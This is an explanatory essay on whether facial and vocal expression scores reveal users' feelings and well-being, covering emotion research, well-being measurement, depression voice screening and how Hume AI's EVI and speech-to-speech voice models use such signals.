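In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) tried to predict people's feelings from their expressions. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The viewers also reported which of 34 emotions they felt and how intensely. The researchers turned each recording into 102 numbers, using a neural network's scores and answers from 3,293 raters whom Hume AI recruited. They used these numbers to predict the average feelings each video produced. They tested each prediction on a video they had left out when fitting the model.

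One American viewer's recorded reaction to a video predicted the average feelings Americans reported with a correlation of 0.26. In Japan, the correlation was 0.14. Averaging many viewers' reactions to the same video raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for the limited number of viewers. The faces predicted 12 distinct kinds of feeling, twice the traditional six.

The low and high figures are consistent. A single American's reaction captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average reaction, so its correlation with that average could be at most √0.145, or about 0.38. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.70 gives about 0.27, close to the observed 0.26. By the same reasoning, averaging ten Americans' reactions would give a correlation of about 0.56.

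This study shows that facial expressions, averaged over many people, contain a lot of information about what a video makes people feel. It is the strongest support here for using expressions in training, because developers can also average reactions. Two features of the study limit how far it applies to ordinary users.

First, the researchers told people to use their faces expressively and to react in a way that would let others understand their feelings. They added this instruction after some pilot participants said they had suppressed their reactions. It probably produced clearer expressions than a laptop camera would record during an afternoon of work, and it meant that the viewers were partly performing.

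Second, the researchers compared each prediction with reports from people other than the person on film, so 0.26 doesn't measure how closely a person's face follows her own feelings. It could underestimate that link, since someone who enjoys a clip that disgusts everyone else may well smile at it. To learn whether a particular user is disappointed, a developer would need a study that compares each person's face with her own report, preferably when nobody has asked her to be expressive.

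*Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed recordings of Japanese viewers secretly filmed while watching clips meant to cause surprise, amusement, disgust or sadness. The viewers rated their own feelings on 16 emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with action units (individual facial movements) rather than whole standard expressions. They found links between the two even though the viewers had no reason to make themselves understood.

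### Display rules and audiences

People also control their faces. Psychologists use the term "display rules" for social norms about which emotions to show and to whom. A waiter who is angry at a rude customer but smiles because his job requires it is masking, which means covering one emotion with the expression of another. Supporters of basic emotion theory use display rules to explain why the expected faces appear so rarely. They argue that anger does produce a scowl, but the waiter suppresses it.

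That may rescue the theory, but it doesn't help a developer, because a camera can't record a scowl that the waiter suppressed. Training on facial expressions would therefore give too little weight to polite users, as it does to people whose faces move little.

Cowen and colleagues found that they could partly correct for differences of this kind between countries. A model fitted to American faces did worse on Japanese ones, and vice versa, until they rescaled the intensity of expressions within each country. Japanese viewers made much weaker expressions of joy and disgust, for example, though the movements had similar meanings. The Japanese-language group had only 61 people, so the study is stronger evidence for the method than for how people in Japan express emotion.

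The behavioural ecology view, which the psychologists Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli have defended, holds that people move their faces to influence others. A scowl warns somebody to back off, and a smile invites them to come closer, whatever the person making it feels. On this view, display rules don't hide a true expression of emotion, because no such expression exists.

Studies of judo champions offer some evidence that smiling depends on more than happiness. Barrett's review describes two studies in which only 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 winners produced a Duchenne smile. All eight Duchenne smiles in the first study occurred while the winner was interacting with someone. Facing an audience predicted smiling better than a winner's reported happiness did. But nearly all the winners were presumably very happy, so their happiness may have varied too little to predict anything.

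People also smile and wince when they are alone, which is hard to explain if expressions are signals to others. Fridlund answers that people can direct a display at someone they imagine, much as they rehearse arguments by themselves. This is plausible, but it makes the view hard to test, because a researcher can leave someone alone in a room but can't rule out that they are imagining company.

*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* combines parts of both accounts. It argues that whether an emotion has an expression depends on the benefits and harms, over human evolution, of showing it to others. For example, parents benefit from showing their children that they fear a dangerous animal. Jealousy, envy and regret, however, appear to have no distinctive facial expression. The lack of one for regret would matter for AI assistants, since a user might feel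 regret on discovering that she shouldn't have taken an assistant's advice.

*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out the appraisal view, which explains expressions by how people judge events rather than by their emotions or audience. On this view, each judgement about an event produces its own part of the expression. Someone who meets an obstacle might lower her brows, whether it is a rude official or a crossword clue. This would explain why people scowl both in anger and in concentration. A developer who accepts this view should consider whether a scowling user has met an obstacle, without assuming that she is angry.

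If the behavioural ecology view is right, a user's sigh at a voice assistant is more like a request than a sign of what she feels. She may be asking for a shorter answer, and the assistant could respond sensibly without knowing her feelings. But users who discovered that sighing worked might start to sigh on purpose. A developer who counted sighs as unhappiness would then record more unhappiness as the product became more responsive.

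### Laughs, sighs and tone of voice

Most of this dispute has been about faces, and the results don't automatically carry over to voices. Laughs, sobs and sighs seem more revealing than a raised eyebrow because people find them harder to fake. But like facial expressions, they can each have several causes. People laugh from amusement, nerves or politeness, and cry from joy as well as grief. Some sighs are deep breaths that reopen collapsed air sacs in the lungs. A sob may be good evidence that something important has happened to a person, but it doesn't reliably show whether she welcomes it.

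The large studies of vocal bursts and prosody behind Hume AI's labels measured perceived emotion, so they don't show whether the speakers felt it. Performed speech doesn't show this either. An actor who performs anger wants listeners to recognise it, so he will probably raise his voice. A customer who is angry with her bank may go quiet and speak with exaggerated politeness. A model trained on actors could classify her as calm and would still score well on any test that also used actors. In the face studies, people's poses matched the expected expressions more closely than their spontaneous movements did, which is a reason to worry about training on performed speech.

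Prosody, the tone and rhythm of speech, may also add little to what the words already convey. If a customer says "I've waited three weeks and I want my money back," the transcript alone gives a developer most of what they need. To measure what prosody adds, researchers could ask callers how frustrated they felt, predict their answers from transcripts alone, and then see how much the predictions improve with prosody scores. In a hypothetical study, transcripts might account for 20% of the variation in callers' answers, and transcripts plus prosody for 24%. Prosody would then add only 4 points, even if it accounted for 12% by itself, because the other 8 points would duplicate information in the transcripts. The researchers would also need to test the model on new callers, because it could otherwise learn which callers tend to complain instead of how complaints sound.

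The voice benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mostly score models against annotators' labels or the style a speaker was trying to perform, rather than against speakers' own reports of what they felt.

### From a scowl to the chance of anger

Bayes' theorem connects how often angry people scowl with what an app's users want to know:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

Suppose people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 5% of their other moments, and are angry 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 are angry, and 15 of those include a scowl. Of the other 950, about 47 include a scowl. So about 24% of the scowls (15 of about 62) occur when the person is angry.

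A scowl raises the chance of anger from 5% to 24%. But an app that labeled every scowl as anger would be wrong about three times out of four, and it would miss 70% of angry moments. The absence of a scowl lowers the chance of anger only slightly, from 5% to just under 4%.

These assumptions also help explain why anger accounted for about half of the actors' scowls rather than a quarter. Anger scenes made up 21% of the photographs, a far higher share than anger takes up in most people's days. If the actors scowled in 30% of those scenes and produced equally many scowls elsewhere, they scowled in roughly 8% of the other scenes. If people scowled at those rates but were angry only 5% of the time, about 16% of their scowls would occur when they were angry.

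Information about the situation or the person can change the answer much more than a better camera could. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Who is scowling, and when | Chance of anger before the scowl | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Chance that the scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average user at an ordinary moment | 5% | 30% | 5% | 24% |
| The same user after a third wrong answer | 40% | 30% | 5% | 80% |
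| The same user reading a difficult contract | 5% | 30% | 25% | 6% |
| A user who almost never scowls unless angry | 5% | 30% | 1% | 61% |
| A user who always frowns at screens | 5% | 30% | 30% | 5% |

After a third wrong answer, an app that reported anger at every scowl would be right 80% of the time. Much of that accuracy comes from the situation, because the chance of anger was already 40% before the user's expression was considered and would still be 33% if the user didn't scowl. A developer could get most of this information by counting wrong answers. The last two users show why a personal baseline matters. A scowl is strong evidence of anger for one of them and no evidence for the other, but an app without their baselines would treat their scowls alike.

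The voice can add evidence. If a raised tone were four times as common in angry moments as in others, hearing one along with a scowl would raise the ordinary user's chance of anger from 24%, the figure for a scowl alone, to 56%. This assumes that scowls and raised tones occur independently of each other, both when she is angry and when she is not. If people also tend to scowl and raise their voices together in a noisy street, the raised tone adds less evidence than calculated here.

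A developer can compare two answers without identifying anger in any one person. Suppose answer A angers 5% of users and answer B angers 15%. With the rates above, 6.25% of the people who get A will scowl, compared with 8.75% of those who get B. The gap is small, but a few thousand conversations would usually be enough to detect it.

The comparison fails if the answers differ in how often they make people scowl for reasons other than anger. Suppose answer C angers 5% of users, as A does, but takes more thought to follow, so 8% of the users who aren't angry scowl at it. About 9.1% of users will scowl at C, slightly more than at B, which angered three times as many people. More data would only make the developer more confident in wrongly concluding that C angers the most users.

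## Whether momentary feelings stand for well-being

If software could measure a user's feelings perfectly, second by second, its developers would know that a tenant was disappointed to learn she had missed the deadline for reclaiming her deposit, but not whether the answer was good for her. That depends on what well-being is, which philosophers dispute, and on how closely feelings follow the other things that make a life go well, which psychologists can partly measure.

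### Pleasure, desires and other goods

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well when people get what they want, or what they would want if they were well informed. Objective-list theorists think things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them.

A hedonist would count the tenant's disappointment as a harm, but would also count any enjoyment she later gets from the money she saved on a lawyer. So even under the theory that gives feelings the most weight, the feeling that follows an answer isn't enough to judge it. A desire theorist would ask whether she wanted the truth, and an objective-list theorist would count knowing it as a benefit in itself, so neither could judge the answer from even a complete record of her feelings.

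In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people a lifetime of pleasant experiences while they floated in a tank. If you would refuse to plug in, you apparently care about actually having friends and doing things, not only about how your life feels. Hedonists can reply that the refusal may come from distrust of the machine or attachment to the life you already have. Developers don't have to resolve this dispute, but if they train an assistant on feelings alone, they are choosing hedonism for users who may reject it.

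### What statisticians ask

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issues guidelines for national surveys of well-being. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) treats people's own experience of their lives as one part of well-being, alongside health, income, safety, knowledge and social connections. It divides that part into life evaluation (how people judge their lives), affect (how they feel) and eudaimonia (whether they find their lives meaningful and feel competent and autonomous).

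The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) includes a core set of three questions that takes about a minute. People rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with life as a whole, how worthwhile the things they do are, and how much pain they have had over the past week. For surveys with room for only one question, the OECD recommends life satisfaction, and its notes tell interviewers that the answer should be a considered judgement, not the person's current mood. Pain is the only feeling in the core set, and the OECD added it in the 2025 edition.

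A longer set of questions covers how much of the previous day people felt happy, worried, calm or sad. Another question in the set, "Did you smile or laugh a lot yesterday?", comes closest to what an expression-measurement API records. Statisticians average the positive answers and subtract the average of the negative ones to get a person's affect balance. The OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual.

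Other questions cover eudaimonia, such as whether people can do what they value and whether they feel a sense of accomplishment on most days. A student working through a hard course might answer yes to both and still report feeling miserable the day before.

Psychologists use experience sampling to measure feelings as they happen. A phone prompts people at random moments to report how they feel. Expression scores could serve a similar purpose without interrupting anyone, but they would cover only the moments when someone is using the product, and people may open an assistant mostly when something has gone wrong.

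### Kahneman's case for adding up moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the best-known case for relying on momentary feelings. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, proposed taking a dense record of how good or bad each moment is, u(t), and adding it up over the period of interest:

total = ∫ u(t) dt

He called the result objective because it follows a fixed rule, although the record itself may consist of people's own reports.

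His main reason for preferring this to asking people afterwards was that people don't properly account for how long an experience lasted when they remember it. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis describe an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed from 14°C to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. When they chose which trial to repeat, they tended to pick the longer one.

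Suppose, for illustration, that the pain in both trials is 8 out of 10 for the first minute, and that in the long trial it then falls steadily to 6 over another 30 seconds, averaging 7. The short trial adds up to 8 × 60 = 480 units of pain, and the long one to 480 + 7 × 30 = 690. But people judge an episode largely by its worst moment and its last, and the average of those is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one. They therefore remember the long trial as less painful, even though it involved more pain in total.

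Adding up momentary feelings makes sense only if people correctly report whether each moment is good or bad and correctly rank moments by intensity. Their reports must also mean the same thing from one person to the next, every moment must count equally, and the order of the feelings must not matter. Order does seem to matter, since winning $1,000 is less thrilling a month after winning $1 million than a month before. Kahneman and Riis answer that the first win changes how the second feels, and the record of feelings already includes that change.

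Expression scores would be hard to compare between people, because some people's faces show far more than others'. Still, Kahneman and Riis expected that devices would one day use physiological measures, particularly a pattern of electrical activity in the brain, to monitor people's feelings almost continuously without bothering them.

They also had good reason to want a measure other than questionnaires. Among 18 wealthy Western countries, national averages of life satisfaction and self-rated health correlated at about 0.85, but self-rated health did not correlate with adult life expectancy. The French rated their health much lower than Americans did and lived three years longer. If they were needlessly gloomy about their health, they may have been about their lives too. This objection applies more to comparing countries than to comparing two versions of an assistant on similar users, because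 differences in how those users answer should mostly cancel out.

### Memory, adaptation and what people care about

By 2005 Kahneman no longer held that life satisfaction was just a flawed measure of experience. He and Riis wrote that people "care deeply about the narrative of their life", and that memories and judgements drive decisions. In a study of holidays, people's wish to repeat a trip depended on how much they remembered enjoying it, not on how much they had enjoyed it at the time. In a 2018 interview Kahneman went further, saying it was much more important for people to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. But I would not treat his change of mind as a refutation of using momentary feelings to measure well-being, because the cold-water result is just as much a problem for anyone who trusts memory.

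People also adapt to misfortune. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, Kahneman says that life is very bad for a person one month after an accident causes paraplegia and substantially less bad after a year. A measure that adds up momentary feelings would therefore show a loss that shrinks with time. A hedonist can accept this and add that outsiders exaggerate how bad the condition is. A critic would answer that the person still can't do many of the things they valued, even if they have become cheerful. The same dispute arises over someone who gets used to having no friends.

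Measures of feeling and of satisfaction can rank two groups in opposite orders. Kahneman and Riis report a study of 1,018 working women in Texas who divided the previous day into episodes and rated their feelings in each. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but felt slightly better during the day. Income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment of the day. An AI adviser that helped these women earn more might make them more satisfied without visibly changing their mood.

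### How closely feelings and satisfaction agree

Berlin and Fors (2017), in *The Association Between Life Satisfaction and Affective Well-Being*, reviewed earlier studies from Western countries and found that most correlations between the two were between 0.3 and 0.6. The table lists some of them, with their own result in the last row.

| Who answered | Period the feelings covered | Correlation with life satisfaction |
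|---|---|---|
| 1,018 working women in Texas | Previous day | 0.38 |
| Adults in 21 countries | Previous week | 0.49 for positive feelings, −0.51 for negative |
| British adults | Previous day | 0.55 for happiness, −0.26 for anxiety |
| Germans aged 40 to 85 | Past months | 0.30 for positive feelings, −0.29 for negative |
| 190 Swedes aged 18 to 50 | One moment, at least two weeks away from the satisfaction question | 0.42 |

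Berlin and Fors sent people 27 text messages at random times over seven weeks, asking how they felt right then. Some messages also asked about life satisfaction. The correlation between momentary feelings and life satisfaction was 0.65 when people answered both questions together. It fell to 0.42 when the answers came about three weeks apart, probably because a good mood makes people rate their whole lives more highly. A developer who checks expression scores against a satisfaction question at the end of a conversation would get an inflated correlation for the same reason.

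A single moment is also a poor guide to how someone usually feels. One person's moods three weeks apart correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.72 for life satisfaction. Correcting for both gives

0.42 / √(0.72 × 0.30) ≈ 0.90

Berlin and Fors report a correlation of 0.91 between how people usually feel and how satisfied they are with their lives, using the unrounded figures, and 0.78 with a longer satisfaction questionnaire. So people who usually feel good are mostly satisfied with their lives. This is the best evidence in this research for caring about users' feelings. However, only 8.4% of the people invited took part, and *Homo Hedonimus* (2022) warns that some errors inflate such correlations. For example, people who answer every question too positively will overstate both their mood and their life satisfaction.

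A developer can get some of this benefit by averaging. If moods on different occasions correlate at 0.30, averaging ten of them should raise the correlation with one report of life satisfaction from 0.42 to about 0.69. Averaging more moods could raise it to at most 0.77. The moods have to come from different days, because Berlin and Fors found that moods within a day resemble each other. A developer would therefore learn much less from ten smiles in one conversation than from ten spread over ten weeks.

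Feelings measured over a whole day are more stable than feelings at a single moment. In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007), 229 women recorded their feelings in a diary over one day and again over another day two weeks later, and the results for the two days correlated at 0.64. Asking people about their day once in the evening isn't quite the same as averaging their feelings from moments during the day, though. *How was your day* (Neubauer et al., 2020) found that both methods distinguish good days from bad ones but give partly different information.

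None of these correlations shows what happens when somebody changes a person's mood. In the Swedish study, people who were long-term sick or had retired early felt much worse and were much less satisfied than people in work. Illness may well lower both mood and satisfaction, but an assistant that cheers up a sick person hasn't treated the illness. Training compares the effects of different answers on people's feelings, so developers need to know whether the answers that improve mood also improve lives.

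### When feeling bad is part of doing well

The OECD's guidelines describe negative emotions as a normal and healthy part of life, and as a warning sign for mental health only when they persist. The OECD's mental health questions therefore cover two weeks rather than one day.

Grief is a hard case for minimising bad feelings. A widower who misses his wife is in pain, but he probably wouldn't want to feel nothing about her death. An assistant that distracted him whenever he mentioned her would improve his expression scores but might leave him with nobody to talk to about her.

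In other cases, something useful feels unpleasant while it is happening. A student may frown for ten minutes over a proof that she will remember because she worked it out herself, whereas she would have smiled if the tutor had shown her the answer. Therapists who treat a fear of dogs may ask the patient to spend time near one, which frightens him during the session but is meant to make him less afraid afterwards. If the clinic scored sessions by how patients felt during them, a casual conversation would score higher than this treatment.

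Students also frown at bad explanations, and a patient can come out of a frightening session no better. Developers can't tell useful discomfort from pointless discomfort by expression alone. They would have to look at later results, such as whether the student could do the next proof unaided.

Pleasant feelings can mislead too. The patient feels relief when he crosses the road to avoid a dog, and the relief encourages him to keep avoiding dogs. A gambler may be thrilled just before a ruinous bet. People in a manic episode can feel wonderful while they spend their savings.

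*A Dark Side of Happiness* (Gruber, Mauss and Tamir, 2011) accepts that happiness generally leads to good outcomes, but reviews evidence that both feeling happy and pursuing happiness can sometimes do harm. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Happiness Has a Dark Side*, the review concludes that some types and degrees of happiness are worse than others, and that making happiness a goal can leave people feeling worse.

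This last finding doesn't fully apply to AI. When developers train an assistant to make users happy, it is the developers who are pursuing happiness, while the users may only want information such as train times. The risk seems greater for a product that keeps telling users their happiness score, because the score gives them a target they can miss.

The choice of which feelings to count as bad can matter. In the Swedish study, people's overall mood correlated at −0.64 with sadness but only −0.35 with tiredness. Berlin and Fors point out that someone can be happy and tired after a workout. An AI fitness coach trained to avoid making users sound tired would presumably recommend less exercise.

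### Screening for depression from a voice

Some researchers skip momentary feelings and try to predict a longer-term condition, usually depression, directly from recordings. This gives developers a more serious outcome than a smile, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers treat as the correct answer.

*Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* tested a voice model on pregnant people without retraining it. The model had an AUC of 0.645 when judged against one depression questionnaire and 0.510 when judged against another, using the same people and recordings (0.5 is chance). The second questionnaire includes physical symptoms, which pregnancy can cause without depression. A separate model that the researchers trained on pregnant people did no better than chance on any group.

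Other results are more encouraging. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* analysed voice messages in which Brazilians described their week or counted from one to ten. Counting is a useful task because everyone says the same words. The paper claims accuracy comparable to a standard questionnaire's, but acknowledges that its sample wasn't very diverse.

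Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, criticize earlier studies as mostly small and highly controlled. They tested a model in an American health system instead. Their model used speakers' words as well as the sound of their voices, so its accuracy can't show how much the voice contributes.

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when few people have the condition. A depression test's sensitivity is the share of depressed people it flags, and its specificity is the share of other people it does not flag. The table shows how often a positive result would be right for an illustrative voice test with 80% for both. It also includes family doctors, who according to *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* identify 47.3% of people with depression and correctly rule it out in 81.3% of those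 without it.

| Who gets the test | Illustrative share with depression | Voice test: positive results that are right | Family doctors: positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a general assistant | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Patients who report low mood | 20% | 50% | 39% |
| A study with equal numbers of each group | 50% | 80% | 72% |

Among 1,000 users of the general assistant, the voice test would flag 40 of the 50 people with depression and 190 people without it. That many false positives might be acceptable if a positive result only led to a short questionnaire, but the test would be a poor basis for telling users they are depressed.

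Developers could instead compare groups of users. If one version of an assistant cut depression from 5% to 4%, the share flagged would fall from 23% to 22.4%. Detecting a drop that small would take roughly 80,000 users in each group. The comparison would also work only if the assistant hadn't changed how people talk, since a chatty assistant might make depressed users sound livelier without making them less depressed.

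### The whole chain in numbers

For a typical product, the path from a recording to well-being still runs through perceived and felt emotion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that expression scores correlate at 0.8 with what listeners perceive, perceptions at 0.3 with what users feel, and momentary feelings at 0.4 with well-being. If each link depends only on the one before, the correlation from end to end is

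0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096

or about 0.10. The 0.3 matches the average that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between the strength of people's feelings and their faces, and the 0.4 is close to the Swedish and Texan results for life satisfaction. The 0.8 is generous, because the best models reached only about 0.4 on LAION's synthetic speech.

A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in well-being. If you picked two users at random, the one with the higher expression score would also have higher well-being about 53% of the time.

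The true figure could be higher if the recording carries information about well-being other than emotion. A hoarse, breathless voice may be a sign of illness even when nobody hears feeling in it, and a model trained directly on health could use that. The figure could also be lower, for example if unhappy users make an effort to sound cheerful.

Whether averaging rescues so weak a signal depends on why users' scores vary. If a single score correlates at r with well-being, and one user's scores on different occasions correlate at s, the average of n scores correlates with well-being at

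r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)s))

If r is 0.096 and s is 0.05, the average of 100 occasions correlates with well-being at 0.39. Most of the variation in that case is passing noise, such as the effect of a bad microphone or a missed bus, and it averages out. If s is 0.3 instead, the correlation reaches only 0.17, because most of what persists from one occasion to the next is unrelated to well-being. Averaging more recordings would not remove these persistent differences, such as a resting frown or a habit of politeness.

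Comparing each user's reactions to different answers removes the effect of a habitual frown, but not errors caused by the content of the answers. Suppose random noise in a single reaction is about 20 points, and bad news lowers scores by 3 points whether or not people needed to hear it. Averaging 10,000 reactions reduces the noise to 0.2 points, but bad news still lowers the score by 3.

Recording people only while they use the product creates another error of this kind. Kahneman's rule adds up the good moments across the whole day. If developers add up only the moments they record, an assistant that chats pleasantly for an hour will score far higher than one that solves a problem in a minute, because the 59 minutes that the quicker assistant saved aren't counted. The women in Texas rated their enjoyment at 4.68 out of 6 when socialising with friends, higher than when commuting or dealing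 with the boss, and recordings made only during product use would miss that enjoyment.

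## How a voice interface uses the scores in conversation

Expression scores that reveal little about a user's well-being could still help a voice assistant choose its next sentence. If a user sounds disappointed, the assistant can slow down or offer to explain. If it has misread her, she can correct it seconds later. Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) works this way.

### One turn in EVI

Suppose the tenant asks about her deposit through an assistant that runs on EVI, learns that she missed the deadline, and says, "Oh. So that's it, then." The developer has connected EVI to another company's language model, which writes the replies.

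Her phone streams the audio to Hume AI as she speaks. According to Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ*, EVI transcribes her words, and its prosody model scores how she said them. Hume AI found the scores more stable for whole sentences than for single words. The prosody model also uses patterns in her language, so the scores may partly repeat information already in the transcript.

EVI also has to detect when the tenant has finished speaking. Hume AI says in *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* that EVI uses tone of voice for this, which makes sense because a falling pitch often marks the end of a statement. Developers control a simpler mechanism, a timer that makes EVI wait for 800 milliseconds of silence by default. An April 2026 update listed on Releasebot let them set it anywhere from 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. If the tenant paused for a second after "Oh", the default timer would run out and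 EVI could reply to "Oh" alone. Raising the limit to two seconds would prevent this, but every reply would then come 1.2 seconds later.

The same update set a minimum length for interruptions, also 800 milliseconds by default. A user who says a quick "no" may therefore not stop EVI, although Hume AI advertises it as "always interruptible".

The outside language model works only with text, so EVI has to describe the tenant's tone in words. Hume AI's *Prompt Engineering for EVI* explains that EVI ranks 48 expressions and adds only the top three, in brackets, after her words. The language model might receive her sentence followed by "quite disappointed, moderately tired, moderately calm".

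The adverbs in the labels can also mislead the language model. "Very sad" in a label means that listeners would very probably call the voice sad, whereas in ordinary English it means intense sadness. A voice with slight but unmistakable sadness could therefore get the same label as a sob, and a model trained on ordinary English may respond to both as if the user were distraught.

In its sample instructions for using the labels, Hume AI recommends that the language model offer sympathy to a user who sounds "quite sad" and entertain one who sounds "very bored", and asks it not to mention the labels. In the guide's example, though, a user says she can't stop thinking about what happened, and the assistant replies that she seems to be "feeling some anxiety". That is a reasonable guess from her words, but the example encourages an assistant to treat the labels as users' feelings, which Hume AI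 advises against.

The language model writes a reply, and Hume AI's own speech-language model speaks it in a tone that it picks to suit the text, the earlier conversation and the user's voice. Hume AI says EVI answers frustration in an apologetic tone and sadness in a sympathetic one. Because a separate model picks the tone, it can be wrong even when the words are right. The two models may also follow different instructions when the prompt is very long, because the speech model uses only the first 7,000 characters. If the developer asks for a calm manner after that point, the language model may write calm sentences that the speech model speaks in a bright tone.

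None of these steps changes either model. The scores affect the current conversation, and training on them is a separate process.

### From the first EVI to EVI 4-mini

Hume AI's *Introducing Hume’s Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* already listed the main features, including prosody scores, end-of-turn detection from tone and a spoken reply to match. Later versions mostly changed which model does each job. EVI 2 followed about six months after the first version, according to VentureBeat's *Who needs GPT-4o Voice Mode?*

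Hume AI made the largest change with EVI 3, announced in May 2025. Cowen's *Introducing EVI 3* describes a single model that handles transcription, language and speech. It processes text and sound as one sequence of small units, called tokens, so a tremor in the user's voice can affect the reply without first being given a label such as "anxious". The model can also start speaking while a slower reasoning model or a web search runs, then work the result into the rest of its answer. EVI 3 still sends developers expression scores with each transcript.

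EVI 4-mini, which TestingCatalog says launched on 1 October 2025, partly reversed this change. It supports 11 languages and responds about 100 milliseconds faster than EVI 3, but it always needs an outside language model and can't give a quick first response by itself. The three text labels therefore matter more in EVI 4-mini, because they are the outside model's only information about the user's voice.

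Hume AI ended support for EVI 1 and EVI 2 on 30 August 2025, according to its *EVI Version*. Hume AI (2026) said in January that it would release its next speech-to-speech model within weeks, but in September its documentation still listed only EVI 3 and EVI 4-mini as supported. EVI remains available despite the company's shift to data and evaluation.

### Models that take in sound directly

OpenAI and Google sell speech-to-speech models that go further than EVI 3 and may never produce an emotion score. An encoder turns the user's audio into vectors or tokens. The model uses these to predict the reply, one piece of sound at a time, and a decoder turns the pieces into a voice. If the tenant's voice drops, the numbers inside the model change and the reply may become gentler, but none of those numbers has to represent disappointment. Developers don't get a list of emotions.

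OpenAI released one such model, gpt-realtime, to developers in August 2025. Google added an option called affective dialogue to its Live API the same year. When a developer turns it on, Gemini adapts the style of its reply to the expression and tone of the user's speech. A later PYMNTS article, *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, relays a report that Google DeepMind was hiring Cowen and several of Hume AI's top engineers to help build voice and emotion technology into its leading models.

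Some newer systems are full-duplex, which means they take in and produce sound at the same time. They don't need a fixed end to the user's turn, and can say "mm-hm" while the user is still talking. *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) counts OpenAI's GPT-Live and Google's Gemini Live among them. Its publisher, Nuance Labs, sells a competing system and compared reply times on 1,785 questions from recorded conversations. The timing of its own system's replies overlapped with the original speakers' by 89%, compared with 35% for the next closest system. The company used its own recordings, so an outside test might give a different ranking. Nuance Labs suggests that GPT-Live and Gemini Live wait longer to avoid cutting users off, which could suit someone who hesitates before admitting that something is wrong.

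A speech-to-speech model can, in principle, use a catch in the voice or a half-suppressed laugh that three emotion labels would leave out. But Chen and colleagues found with their LISTEN benchmark that models with access to the sound often rely on the words.

### What developers can inspect and change

The designs differ most when something goes wrong. This table shows what the developer can do if a user complains that the assistant was cheerful about her bad news.

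| Design | Inspect | Correct | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | The words that the language model received and the reply it wrote | The transcription, the instructions or the language model | No use of tone to switch off |
| Expression scores plus a language model | Also the scores for each sentence | Also the labels and the rules for responding to them | The labels, though the speech model may still use the user's tone |
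| Speech-to-speech | The recording, the reply and sometimes a transcript | The instructions or the whole model | A setting such as affective dialogue, where one exists |

With EVI, the developer can look up the conversation and check whether the scores failed to reflect her disappointment or the language model failed to respond to it. The two problems need different fixes. The conversation is stored only if the developer lets Hume AI keep the data, because chat history isn't available to accounts with no data retention.

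Developers who don't want EVI to use emotion can turn off the extra instructions that Hume AI adds to their prompts, but the language model still receives the emotion labels, without any guidance about them. A developer who runs their own language model could delete the labels before using the message. Even then, Hume AI's speech model would still base its tone partly on the user's voice.

Speech-to-speech models give the developer less to examine. According to OpenAI's documentation, a separate model transcribes the user's speech, and its transcript may differ from how the speech-to-speech model interpreted the audio. The developer could ask the speech-to-speech model which emotion it detected, but the answer would also be generated text and might not reflect what shaped the earlier reply.

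A visible score makes it easier to test what caused a reply, though it doesn't prove the cause, since a language model's reply may not depend on the labels it receives. The developer can resend the same words with "disappointed" changed to "amused" and see whether the reply changes. To run the same test on a speech-to-speech model, they would need several recordings of the same sentence in different tones, all with the same speed and background noise.

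Developers can also add a separate measurement to any voice agent. In Hume AI's November 2026 tests, its Audio Decision API took an average of 0.22 seconds per question, fast enough to check for frustration before many replies. In its launch post, the company describes asking dozens of questions every few seconds during a live call, but calls live applications "a longer-term opportunity".

### "I'm fine"

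Suppose a clinic's voice assistant calls a man two days after knee surgery and asks how he is doing. He says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. He may be in pain and reluctant to say so, he may have just woken up, or he may always talk like that.

An assistant that works only from the transcript gets the words "I'm fine" and will probably go on to its next question. If that question is "How bad is the pain from 0 to 10?", this may not matter, because a good script can get the information without measuring emotion.

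EVI might add the labels "quite tired, moderately sad, moderately calm". In its sample instructions, Hume AI tells the language model to watch for a mismatch between words and tone and to address it out loud, so the assistant might answer, "You say you're fine, but you sound a bit down." That could relieve a man who was hiding his pain, but a man who was only tired might find it intrusive, and one whose voice is flat because of Parkinson's disease might hear it on every call. The developer could instead tell the assistant to ask one neutral question, without naming an emotion, whenever the words and tone differ.

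A riskier sample rule from Hume AI has the assistant treat a mixture of contempt and amusement as a sign of sarcasm and always reply with something witty and sarcastic. If the prosody model mistook a groan of pain for contempt and amusement, a clinic's assistant using this rule would reply sarcastically to a patient who needed a nurse. Developers can read the rule and delete it before that happens.

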